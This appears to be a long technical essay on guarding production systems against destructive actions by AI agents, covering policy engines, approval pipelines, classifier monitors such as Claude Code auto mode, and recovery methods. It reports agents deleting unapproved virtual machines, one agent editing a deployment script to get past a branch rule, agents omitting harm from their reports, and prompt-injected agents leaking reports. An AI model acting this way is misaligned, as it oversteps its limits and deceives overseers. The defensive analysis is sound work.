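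*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy engine of the same name that can also limit how many times an agent takes an action. A rule may allow one deletion per task, and Agenra counts the deletion before running it, so a failed attempt still uses up the allowance. A quota like this caps n in the formula for expected loss, n × p × L. Each action must also be allowed by two permission lists, one from the user and one from the application's owner.

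Limiting how many times each permission can be used makes the rules harder to change safely. Suppose a task may delete databases A and B once each. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. Agenra always uses the first matching permission that has any allowance left. An administrator now widens the first permission to cover either database, which seems harmless. But if the agent deletes A first, it uses up the first permission. It can then delete A again, which the administrator meant to forbid, and can no longer delete B, which the administrator meant to allow.

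Agenra can check changes to a set of rules before anyone uses them. The researchers wrote 51 such changes, and Agenra approved the 21 that kept all previously permitted work possible and none of the other 30. It checks only whether the old work remains possible, so it would approve a change that let an agent send two reports instead of one, even if the second report should never go out.

Of these designs, Agenra has the strongest claim to pass Anderson's third test. The researchers wrote its core in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, and proved important properties of the code that makes the decisions. But the proofs don't cover the separate layer of Python code that passes calls to the core, or tools that do more than they declare. In one experiment, a tool declared fewer deletions than it performed, and Agenra let through a deletion that nobody had permitted. The barrier between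 the agent and the monitor also can't contain arbitrary Python code, so a coding agent would have to run its own programs elsewhere, for example in a sandbox.

The trials with live agents show less benefit than the proofs might suggest. Without a guard, Qwen sent a confidential report in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and Hermes did so in 1 of 20. Agenra stopped every such attempt, but so did a simpler guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand. In the GitHub tests with three configurations of newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard. Agenra's main advantage is therefore managing complicated rules, and a company with one short rule set may not need it.

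MiniScope, a 2025 framework, works on the scopes of an OAuth token. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it first works out which scopes contain others. For example, permission to edit every file contains permission to edit one. Where this ordering leaves several choices, it uses an optimisation program to choose the set with the lowest weight. Someone has to set these weights because containment can't rank every pair of scopes. Neither permission to read every customer record nor permission to delete one log file contains the other.

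The service that issued the token then checks each request, so the agent can't alter that check from its own machine. But MiniScope can't choose a scope that the service doesn't offer. A token may also keep a scope after the agent finishes the step that needed it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal over the whole task, and a system can do the first without the second.

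### A rule set for database maintenance

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to clean up login sessions every week. The agent should check the size of two tables, delete expired sessions in batches and rebuild one index (a structure that speeds up searches). The shop gives it a tool for each job. The rules below use simplified Progent notation, plus a quota like Agenra's.

```text
forbid run_sql

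allow  table_size     when database == "shop"
                      and table in ["sessions", "carts"]

allow  purge_rows     when database == "shop"
                      and table == "sessions"
                      and older_than_days >= 30
                      and max_rows <= 10000

allow  rebuild_index  when database == "shop"
                      and index == "sessions_expiry"

limit  purge_rows     to 5 calls per task

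otherwise block, and return "Not permitted. Stop and report this."
```

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purge 10,000 sessions older than 30 days | Allowed | It meets every condition |
| Purge 10,000 orders older than 30 days | Blocked | No rule allows purging `orders` |
| Purge all sessions, whatever their age | Blocked | The minimum age is 30 days |
| Use `run_sql` to drop the `sessions` table | Blocked | A rule forbids this tool |
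| Purge a sixth batch of sessions | Blocked | The agent has used its quota |

The agent can delete at most five batches of 10,000 old sessions in one task, or 50,000 rows. The shop can calculate this limit without knowing which model the agent uses or what a stranger has written in a bug report.

The engine already blocks anything that no rule allows, but the first line keeps `run_sql` banned even if someone later adds a rule that allows it, because the ban takes priority. Progent also lets a company put such bans in a fixed layer of rules, which the rules for a particular task can't override.

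Progent stores its rules in JSON Schema, a common format for describing data. A JSON Schema limit on `max_rows` has no effect on a call that omits `max_rows`, unless the rule also makes the argument required. If the purge tool treats a missing limit as "no limit", the agent could delete every old session in one call.

The calculation also assumes that the tools work as described. If `purge_rows` measured age from when a customer first logged in, it could delete sessions that customers were still using. And if the tool's database account could delete any table, a bug in the tool could bypass the limits. Restricting that account to the `sessions` table adds a second limit that doesn't depend on the policy engine.

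### Why rules on command text miss things

The rule set works because each tool, unlike a shell, has separate arguments for the database, the table and the age of the rows. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a checker for Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. Pi's tools for reading, writing and editing files each take a path, but its shell tool takes one string that can contain any command. A rule can judge that string only by predicting what the command will do.

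If a company blocks every command that contains `DROP TABLE`, an agent could still put the same instruction in a migration file and run it, or write a Python script that connects to the database. It could also use `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table without dropping it. The agent might do any of these without trying to evade the rule, since they are all normal ways to work. The Prisma command that emptied a personal website's database would have passed this filter.

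File paths cause similar trouble. A rule might allow deletions from any path that begins with `/logs/`. The path `/logs/../customers` passes, but it leads to `/customers`, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". A safer check works out the real location, following any links such as the junctions in the stock-options case, before comparing it with the rule.

Claude Code both checks commands and limits what they can write to. When it approves sandboxed commands automatically, it still asks for confirmation before running the deletion commands `rm` or `rmdir` on the user's home directory. A Python script can delete the same files without using either command, but the sandbox's limit on writing applies whichever program deletes them.

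The equivalent place to limit actions on a database is the database itself. PostgreSQL checks the account's rights each time it receives a `DROP TABLE` statement, whether the statement came from a shell, a script or a migration tool. A cloud API can do the same for requests to delete a disk. Christodorescu and colleagues give a similar example for agents that use a web browser, where a rule about mouse clicks makes little sense because a click's effect depends on the page. The research system ceLLMate instead checks the requests that the browser sends to the website, which show what the action would do.

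A database can detect an account's attempt to delete 10,000 sessions, but it has no record that the user asked only for a report, or that the agent has just read instructions from a stranger. A policy engine can take these facts into account. The two checks fail in different ways, so a company with valuable data has good reason to use both. The database's limit should come first, because it still applies when the agent finds a route that the policy engine doesn't cover.

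### When a model writes the rules

The shop could write its rules by hand because the job is the same every week. A general coding agent may get a different job every hour, and few people would write new rules each time. Progent therefore has a model write the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything a stranger might have written. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more.

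A separate program, called an SMT solver, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones would not. The new rules are safe to apply automatically only if they allow no such call. Progent requires approval for any other change. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

This check prevents the model from giving the agent more power without approval, but it has nothing to compare the first rules with. If a user writes "clean up the database", the model's first rules might allow the agent to drop tables, and every later change could pass the check while that permission remained. The solver also can't determine whether the agent needs a new permission, only whether the permission is new.

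In the main test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate of 1.0% is therefore mostly evidence that GPT-4o wrote good rules for these tasks, and weaker evidence about the solver. Other models wrote worse rules, though attack success stayed below 5% with all of them. Malicious text aimed at the rule-writing model raised the rate only slightly. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious address.

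Sharma and colleagues found the same dependence on the model when they measured leakage, which changed with the model that made the decisions and when they asked the same questions again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a manipulated prompt may lead a model to request broader permissions than the user intended. If a model chose the rules, what the agent can do still depends on a model, even when enforcement is completely predictable.

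This matters much less if people set the outer limits. A company can write a short, fixed list of what no task may do in production, such as dropping tables or changing permissions, and let a model add stricter rules. If the model makes a mistake, the agent may get more access than its task needs but can't exceed the fixed limits. The model may also make the rules too strict for the agent to finish its work. The review recommends measuring these false refusals, along with delays and the burden on users, instead of counting only the attacks a system stops.

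### Permitted actions that still do harm

Even well-written rules can allow a harmful action. In the OpenAI session described earlier, a user approved deleting three virtual machines, and the agent deleted work on three others. A rule that allowed the agent to delete virtual machines would have permitted this, but a rule that allowed it to delete only the three approved machines would have stopped it, because the agent's request included the machines' names.

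Some harmful requests contain nothing that a rule could use to block them. Suppose the shop is investigating a fraud, and the old login sessions show where the thief connected from. The agent deletes them in its weekly cleanup, as the shop asked. The table, the age of the rows and their number are all within the limits. The shop could mark records that investigators need and make the purge tool skip them, but somebody would have to think of this before the cleanup runs.

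## Separating the proposal of a change from its approval and execution

A company can have the agent draft a change, a reviewer check its effects, and a separate deployment pipeline with its own identity carry it out. The agent then has only proposal access, and the credential that allows deletion is never on the agent's machine. A reviewer who knew about the fraud investigation would have stopped the shop's weekly cleanup if they had seen which sessions the agent was about to delete.

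### One change, from plan to record

Suppose an auditor tells the shop to encrypt its orders database. The shop runs on AWS and describes its cloud resources in Terraform files. The agent finds the database's entry, changes `storage_encrypted = false` to `true`, and submits the edit for review.

The pipeline then runs `terraform plan` with a credential that can read the cloud account but not change it. Terraform compares the edited files with what exists and works out what it would have to create, change or delete. In simplified form, the result is:

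```text
aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
    storage_encrypted: false -> true   (forces replacement)

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy
```

AWS can't encrypt an existing database of this kind in place, so Terraform would delete the live database and create an empty one. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's edit would see one changed word, which the auditor had asked for. The deletion appears only in Terraform's plan. A short script in the pipeline can list every deletion in the plan at the top of the review page.

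The reviewer rejects this plan, and the agent drafts a safer route. While the shop briefly stops taking orders, the pipeline copies the data into a new, encrypted database and switches the application over. That plan destroys nothing. A week later the agent proposes deleting the old database, and this time the deletion is intended:

1. The pipeline saves the plan as a file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
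2. The reviewer checks that nothing still uses the old database and approves the plan. The approval covers that hash and nothing else.
3. A second pipeline job, using a role that only it can take on, computes the hash again. If it matches, the job gives the saved file to Terraform, which carries out the steps in it. Terraform refuses if its state file has changed since the plan.
4. The pipeline records who asked for the change, which agent drafted it, what the plan contained, who approved it and what happened. The agent can't write to this record.

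Tying the approval to a plan would have helped in the OpenAI session with the three virtual machines, because the agent's substitutes would have produced a different plan, which nobody had approved. A log of approvals would also show whether an engineer had approved Kiro's deletion, which outsiders could not tell after the Cost Explorer outage.

### When the plan changes after approval

The simplest way to break this design is to approve one plan and run another. If the second job runs `terraform apply` without the saved plan file, Terraform makes a new plan, and an automated job usually tells it to skip the confirmation, so anything that has changed since the approval is applied without review. Code review has the same weakness. If the agent adds another edit to a proposal after a reviewer approves it, the approval still stands. GitHub can cancel approvals when new edits arrive, but an administrator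 has to turn this on.

A matching hash proves that the plan is unchanged, but the systems it affects may have changed since it was approved. If a colleague connects a reporting tool to the old database on Wednesday, Monday's approval is based on a fact that is no longer true. Terraform's own check won't catch this, because a new connection doesn't alter the state file. The shop can make approvals expire after an hour and have the pipeline check for recent connections just before it deletes anything.

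### When the agent can edit the pipeline

The approval step is a few lines in a file. If that file is in the repository where the agent works, and the pipeline runs the version on the agent's branch, the agent can remove the step, even without intending harm. GPT-6 Astra edited a deployment script to get past a branch rule, possibly because it treated the rule as another obstacle to finishing the task.

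The shop therefore has to keep the pipeline's definition where the agent can't edit it, or require a different team to approve any edits. The cloud provider can enforce the same boundary by giving the production role only to jobs that run from the protected main branch. A job from the agent's branch would then fail even if the agent had rewritten the whole job.

Terraform files can call other programs while Terraform computes the plan, so a proposed change may run code before anyone has read it. The planning job should therefore hold no credential that can change production. Even read access needs care, because Terraform's state file can contain passwords.

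### When the reviewer can't judge the effect

A plan with three hundred changes and one deletion is hard to review, especially if the resource to be deleted has a name like `db-7`. Terraform records that a database exists but not whether its contents matter. The pipeline can look up some of the missing facts, such as the row count and the time of the last write, and show them beside the name.

The agent's description of a change is a poor substitute for the change's computed effect. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents often failed to mention harm they had caused, and a description written after a prompt injection may contain whatever the attacker wants the reviewer to believe. The review page should show the computed effect first and label the description as written by the agent.

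Many changes have no planning tool. The effect of a migration depends on the rows in the database, and the effect of a shell command depends on the programs it starts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for rebuilding a program. The project's Makefile defines what `clean` does, so an approver who reads only the command can't tell whether it will delete the build folder, which the next step recreates, or the source code and its history.

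Their system, Caper, runs the command first and asks for approval afterwards:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container (an isolated environment) in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with networking disabled, and records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses this record into a report with a median size of 0.9 KB, about 1% of the raw data.
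4. A separate model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow the effects.
5. If it allows them, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also destroys a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The twins are needed because an approver could prevent all harm by blocking everything. The last three rows of the table use the same approving model. It reads the conversation and the command in all three, and in the last two it also gets information about the command's effects.

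| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it also blocked most legitimate work, and people will soon turn off an approver that does that. The model could separate the dangerous tasks from the safe ones only when it had the observed effects. In one case, a user asked for a database migration, and the migration command also dropped three tables. Caper blocked the command because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

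The timing of the judgement also mattered. An older system, YoloFS, lets the command run, then shows the agent a summary of the changes and relies on it to undo them. The agent undid the changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues tested their own design, ran each task once, and did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it disables the network. This means a company can't use it unchanged to rehearse a request to a live database or a cloud API. The company can run a migration on a recent copy of the database and show the reviewer how many rows each table gained or lost, which is close to a Terraform plan. But the copy holds real customer data and needs the same protection as the original.

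### How people respond to approval prompts

Most coding agents ask for approval in a much cruder way. Before running a command, the host shows the command to the developer, who clicks to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 commands in 100 are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. The number of people who turn off prompts is stronger evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks bypassed or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

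Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent researches a task and writes a proposal before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these proposals, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a command that comes after many others in a day. But a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user noticed a danger. Anthropic's manual page *permission modes* lists the option as "No, keep planning", and a user may choose it because they prefer a different design.

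A Claude Code plan also binds the agent far less than a saved Terraform plan does. It is text written by the model, not a computed list of effects, and nothing checks that the agent's later actions match the approved plan. Approval switches the session to another permission mode. Under the first option on the menu, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews those actions.

Measuring vigilance directly requires showing people a command they should refuse. Anthropic reports doing this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

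Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The set-up may exaggerate the gap. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and people probably look harder at a command that could wipe out their company's database. The commands were also flagrant, which suits a classifier. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this study, so the 89% is hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

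Even if working developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss most of them. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved 83% of the dangerous ones. Asking less often therefore wouldn't fix this kind of prompt.

Testers clicking through command prompts refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed. If either the testers or the classifier could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

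### Models as approvers

Anthropic calls its classifier system auto mode. For each action that needs review, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the second model to make a bad decision, and the tools' outputs, which could contain a prompt injection.

The classifier reviews an action in two stages. The first is a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if uncertain. The classifier reasons about the action at length only if the first stage blocks it. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

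Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the full system missed more of the 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the quick stage alone. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

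A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, reported a much worse result. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 operations requests in simulated environments. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They varied in how explicit they were, how many items they could refer to, and whether they concerned a high-impact system such as production. For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

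The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%). The classifier reviewed 160 of the 253 actions. Among those, it let through 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. With auto mode on, the agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when nothing checked its actions.

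| Test | Harmful actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' sessions, March | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ambiguous operations requests, April | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Dangerous commands in the tester study, August | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |

### Why the tests disagree

These rates describe different collections of actions, so they can all be correct. Ordinary coding sessions consist mostly of routine steps such as running tests, and a classifier can easily clear thousands of those, which explains the 0.4%. In the stress test, every safe action changed something, often right beside an item that the agent had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job for one ticket while the queue also held a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

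The dangerous actions differed too. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, which probably makes it easier than the full range of mistakes. Ji and colleagues instead built requests in which the limits of the user's permission were hard to judge. Anthropic's own analysis suggests that the classifier is weakest at judging those limits. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

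In the stress test, the miss rate showed no consistent trend as the wording of requests became more explicit, which offers little support for writing clearer requests as a way to reduce misses. Higher stakes made the classifier stricter, but false alarms rose more than misses fell. Between the low-impact and high-impact environments, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

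The stress test was limited to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four kinds of artificial task. A model graded most of the results, although a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 44. The test also measured auto mode as it was in April. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates*, describes a June release that added blocks on destructive Git commands and on commands that destroy infrastructure, so the 81% and 17% figures may no longer hold.

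Later tests fill only part of the gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic reports that changes to the classifier then cut its miss rate on these examples from 12% to 7%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against recent Claude models without the classifier, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance. Willison (2026), an independent developer who has long warned about prompt injection, responded that he wants more independent confirmation.

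Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on their tasks with harmful tools, and 62.7% of those tasks ended in harm. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna as the classifier, so this isn't the rate Anthropic's customers would see. The rate fell to 6.9% when they kept the same agent and approving model but showed the approver the observed effects. The information an approver gets can evidently matter more than the choice of approving model.

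In the formula for expected loss, n × p × L, an approver reduces p, the chance that an action is a destructive error, but not L, the loss from an error that gets through. If an agent's own error rate is 1 in 10,000, a classifier that misses 17% of errors lowers it to about 1 in 59,000. A classifier that misses 81% lowers it only to about 1 in 12,000, and approvers who performed like the testers would lower it by about the same amount.

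Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high ...", and it repeated the advice in August, when it made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. Auto mode initially remained opt-in for enterprise and API customers, to give their administrators time to review the change. In newer versions, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless an administrator has chosen otherwise or the organisation uses the configuration for US health-privacy law. Unattended runs start in manual mode and refuse any action that needs approval and hasn't received it in advance.

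### When a person's approval is worth having

That recommendation makes sense only if the person reviews something better than a stream of commands. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The shop's pipeline needs to interrupt someone only when a plan would destroy something, perhaps twice a month. The reviewer can then spend ten minutes on each request and find out who uses the database. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study is some evidence that rarity helps, but even 17% is too low for rarity to be enough.

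The request also has to describe the effect of the change. "Delete the orders database, which received its last order two minutes ago" gives a reviewer a reason to stop, but a command that does the same thing may look routine. The evidence for this comes mainly from models, since Wu and colleagues did not test people. People probably need the information at least as much, because neither a person nor a model can tell from `make clean` what it will delete.

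Finally, the agent must not be able to approve its own proposal. If it controls the developer's screen, it can click an approval button there. If its machine holds the developer's GitHub login, it can submit a change under its own account and approve it under the developer's. A safer arrangement sends the request to a phone or requires a physical security key, and rejects any approval from the identity that made the proposal. The pipeline should write the text of the request, because a summary written by the agent may leave out part of the change.

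Separating proposal from approval and execution takes time, which is a drawback when a payment service is down at three in the morning. The company can avoid most of the delay by deciding in advance which repairs need no approval, such as deleting old logs through an account that can delete nothing else. If the repair would delete a database, waiting for someone to wake up and read the plan usually does less harm than a mistaken deletion would.

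## Making destructive actions recoverable

Requiring approval makes a mistaken deletion less likely, and recovery reduces the harm if one still happens. An agent that wrongly deletes one table per thousand tasks may be acceptable if a developer can restore the table in a minute, but it is unacceptable if the table is permanently lost.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for building agents around recoverable actions. It argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to predict it from the code. Its system therefore lets the agent act first, then lets the user keep or undo the result. For actions that can't be undone, the system limits what the agent can reach.

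Undo is often less complete than the word suggests. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- Someone has recorded the whole earlier state.
- Whoever made the change can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS's recovery met only the first, because it depended on Railway's staff and came after customers had arrived to collect their cars.

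### Copies and branches

The earliest protection is to let the agent work on a copy of the database. A full copy of a 200 GB database needs another 200 GB of storage. A branch needs less because it starts by sharing the original's data and copies only the parts that change. If a migration alters 2 GB, the branch might need only a few extra gigabytes. The developer can undo the migration by deleting the branch, as long as no one has applied the migration to the live database.

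*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) tested six ways of branching a database on five kinds of agent work, and none completed all five within the two-hour limit. Of the two most capable systems, Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch, but Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes built up. The tests were demanding. One called for a thousand branches, whereas a company rehearsing a migration needs one. Agents do use branches heavily, though. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

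Neon also has to keep old data as long as any branch depends on it, so forgotten branches add to the storage bill. And it can't merge a branch back into the original, so the company has to run the migration again on the live database, which may have changed since the rehearsal.

### Transactions

A transaction groups database commands so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose an agent expects to delete about 40,000 expired sessions:

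```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM sessions WHERE created_at < now();
-- the database reports 4,000,000 deleted rows
ROLLBACK;
```

The agent compared the wrong column, so the command matched every session. PostgreSQL keeps the old rows until the transaction ends, so `ROLLBACK` can restore them almost immediately, but not after a `COMMIT`. Keeping a transaction open for hours is a poor solution because it blocks other users and stops the database from clearing out old rows.

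An agent can't roll back a transaction that has already been committed. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents write to SQLite databases and found that it committed every update before returning a result, so a later `ROLLBACK` had nothing to undo. A safer tool would open a transaction, check how many rows the update changed, and commit only if that number is within a limit.

To make database changes reversible, GoEX can either hold a transaction open or have the model write a reverse command. The reverse command lets other users keep working but may be wrong, so GoEX first tries it on a small mock database. Patil and colleagues don't report how often this works.

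### Soft delete and Railway's 48 hours

A soft delete hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. The data stays where it was, so undoing the deletion takes little time and loses nothing. The main drawback is the extra storage.

Railway's 48-hour delay is a soft delete, but until April 2026 it covered only deletions made on the website, not API requests like the one at PocketOS. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had long relied on the API carrying out requests immediately. When Railway extended the delay to the API, it also began delaying the deletion of the volume's backups.

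The old arrangement protected people better than it protected programs, even though people are more likely to notice a mistake as they make it. Putting the delay in the deletion operation itself applies it to every deletion, however it is requested. This has a small drawback for legitimate scripts, since a pipeline that creates and deletes 50 test volumes a day would now have about 100 of them awaiting permanent deletion at any time.

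Even so, 48 hours is short. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the team can undo it only until six on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. The delay also applies only to volume deletion. If the agent instead connects to the database and runs `DROP TABLE`, the volume still exists and Railway has no volume deletion to reverse.

A soft delete doesn't protect data from an agent whose credential also allows permanent deletion. In an AWS storage bucket that keeps old versions of files, an ordinary delete request only hides a file, but a request that names a particular version erases that version permanently. If an agent with both permissions is asked to reduce the storage bill, it might delete some files, find that the hidden versions still cost money, and erase those too. The files would have stayed recoverable if the agent had lacked permission to erase versions.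 The company also has to withhold permission to shorten any waiting period before permanent deletion. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether a Railway token can end the 48-hour delay early. If it can, the delay protects against a single mistaken request, but an agent that keeps trying to delete the volume could still succeed.

### Point-in-time recovery

Point-in-time recovery can also undo a committed `DROP TABLE`. The company stores a full copy of the database and a log of every change since. An engineer can then load the copy onto a new server and replay the log up to just before the mistake. This works as long as the company keeps both the copy and the log. It requires extra storage, and a restore may take hours, although Neon can instead use its log to open a branch at a past moment.

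Restoring an earlier state also removes any good work done after the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit text files that someone else then edited. Restoring the earlier snapshot erased the other person's work in every case. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version, kept the later work when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An engineer can recover database rows in a similar way by restoring the old state beside the live database and copying back only the missing rows.

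### Backups that the agent's credential can't touch

All these methods can fail if the agent's credential also covers the stored data. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted a database on Amazon's cloud together with its snapshots. The last protection is therefore a complete copy in another account or at another site, where the agent's credential doesn't work. A separate backup program can read from production and write to that account, so production doesn't need permission to change the copies.

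Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) argues that an agent needs broad authority to be useful, and that this authority extends to ordinary backups in the same account. Snowflake sells write-once backups that even the account's administrator can't change or delete, so an agent with administrative privileges can't either. However, a company that backs up the wrong data has to keep it until the retention period ends.

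A separate backup can still hold bad data. If an agent overwrites customers' addresses and nobody notices for a month, a company that keeps 30 days of backups may have no good copy left. Keeping a few older copies helps. Rehearsing a restore also helps, because the makers of the Swedish television show didn't learn that their backup system had failed until they needed it.

### How much data, and how long

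After a destructive action, the recovery time is how long the service is down, and the recovery point is how much recent data the company loses, expressed as a length of time. When Crane first restored PocketOS's database from an old backup, the recovery point was three months.

Suppose an online shop takes 120 orders an hour. It backs up its database at 02:00 and copies the log to another account every five minutes. At 14:10, an agent deletes the volume that holds the database, and someone notices at 14:25. Undoing a soft delete takes five minutes. Loading a full backup takes three hours, and replaying the day's log takes one more.

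| Method | Recovery point | Recovery time | Orders erased | Orders missed while down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the soft delete | 0 | 20 minutes | 0 | 40 |
| Backup plus log | Up to 5 minutes | 4 hours 15 minutes | Up to 10 | 510 |
| Backup alone | 12 hours 10 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes | 1,460 | 390 |

Replaying the log saves at least 1,450 orders but keeps the shop closed for another hour. If each erased or missed order costs the shop $50, the accident costs $2,000 with the soft delete, up to $26,000 with the backup and log, and $92,500 with the backup alone. The agent would have to make this mistake 46 times as often with the soft delete as with the backup alone for the expected loss to be the same. But if the agent drops the tables and leaves the volume in place, the soft delete doesn't help and the shop has to use one of the slower methods.

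### Prisma 8 removes the reset command

Prisma, whose software emptied the database behind a personal website in July 2026, has removed some of its most dangerous commands instead of adding an undo. In the company's account, Madden explains that `prisma migrate reset` wiped the database and that older versions suggested it whenever the database reached a state they couldn't handle. Warnings in database tools often named the option that would bypass them, and agents used it. In one case, he writes, a request to change a single field ended with 87 dropped tables.

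Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow (scratch) database. In the July case, the agent had set the shadow database's address to that of the live database. Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. Each database also stores its current version, and a migration written for a different version will not run.

Prisma 8 can still drop a table or a column, and Prisma warns that this change is permanent. Its `db update` command stops and lists the operations that would destroy data. The `-y` option accepts only the operations in the current plan, whereas the old option accepted any data loss. But Madden doesn't say that a person has to supply the `-y`, so an agent might accept the list itself.

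Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with the production credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans a service that would hold those credentials, test each migration on a copy of the database and make a backup just before running it in production. Prisma has published no figures on whether accidents have become less frequent.

### Undo for agents that repair live systems

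An agent that repairs a cloud service also restarts programs and changes settings, which a database transaction can't reverse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that undoes such changes in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines:

1. The system records the current state before a repair, which may use at most 20 commands.
2. It adds each change to a stack, along with the state beforehand. It refuses commands that have no undo or replaces them. For example, it turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume.
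3. It calculates a severity score from the alerts, the breaches of service guarantees and the number of unhealthy machines.
4. If the score is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, a fixed procedure reverses them, starting with the latest, and the agent tries another plan.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 simulated failures when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying. It fixed 3 when it retried without undoing, and 2 when it had only one attempt. The test was small and the model is old, but the gap suggests that undo can make an agent more useful as well as safer, because the effects of failed repairs otherwise accumulate. The full system took about 14 minutes per problem on average, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

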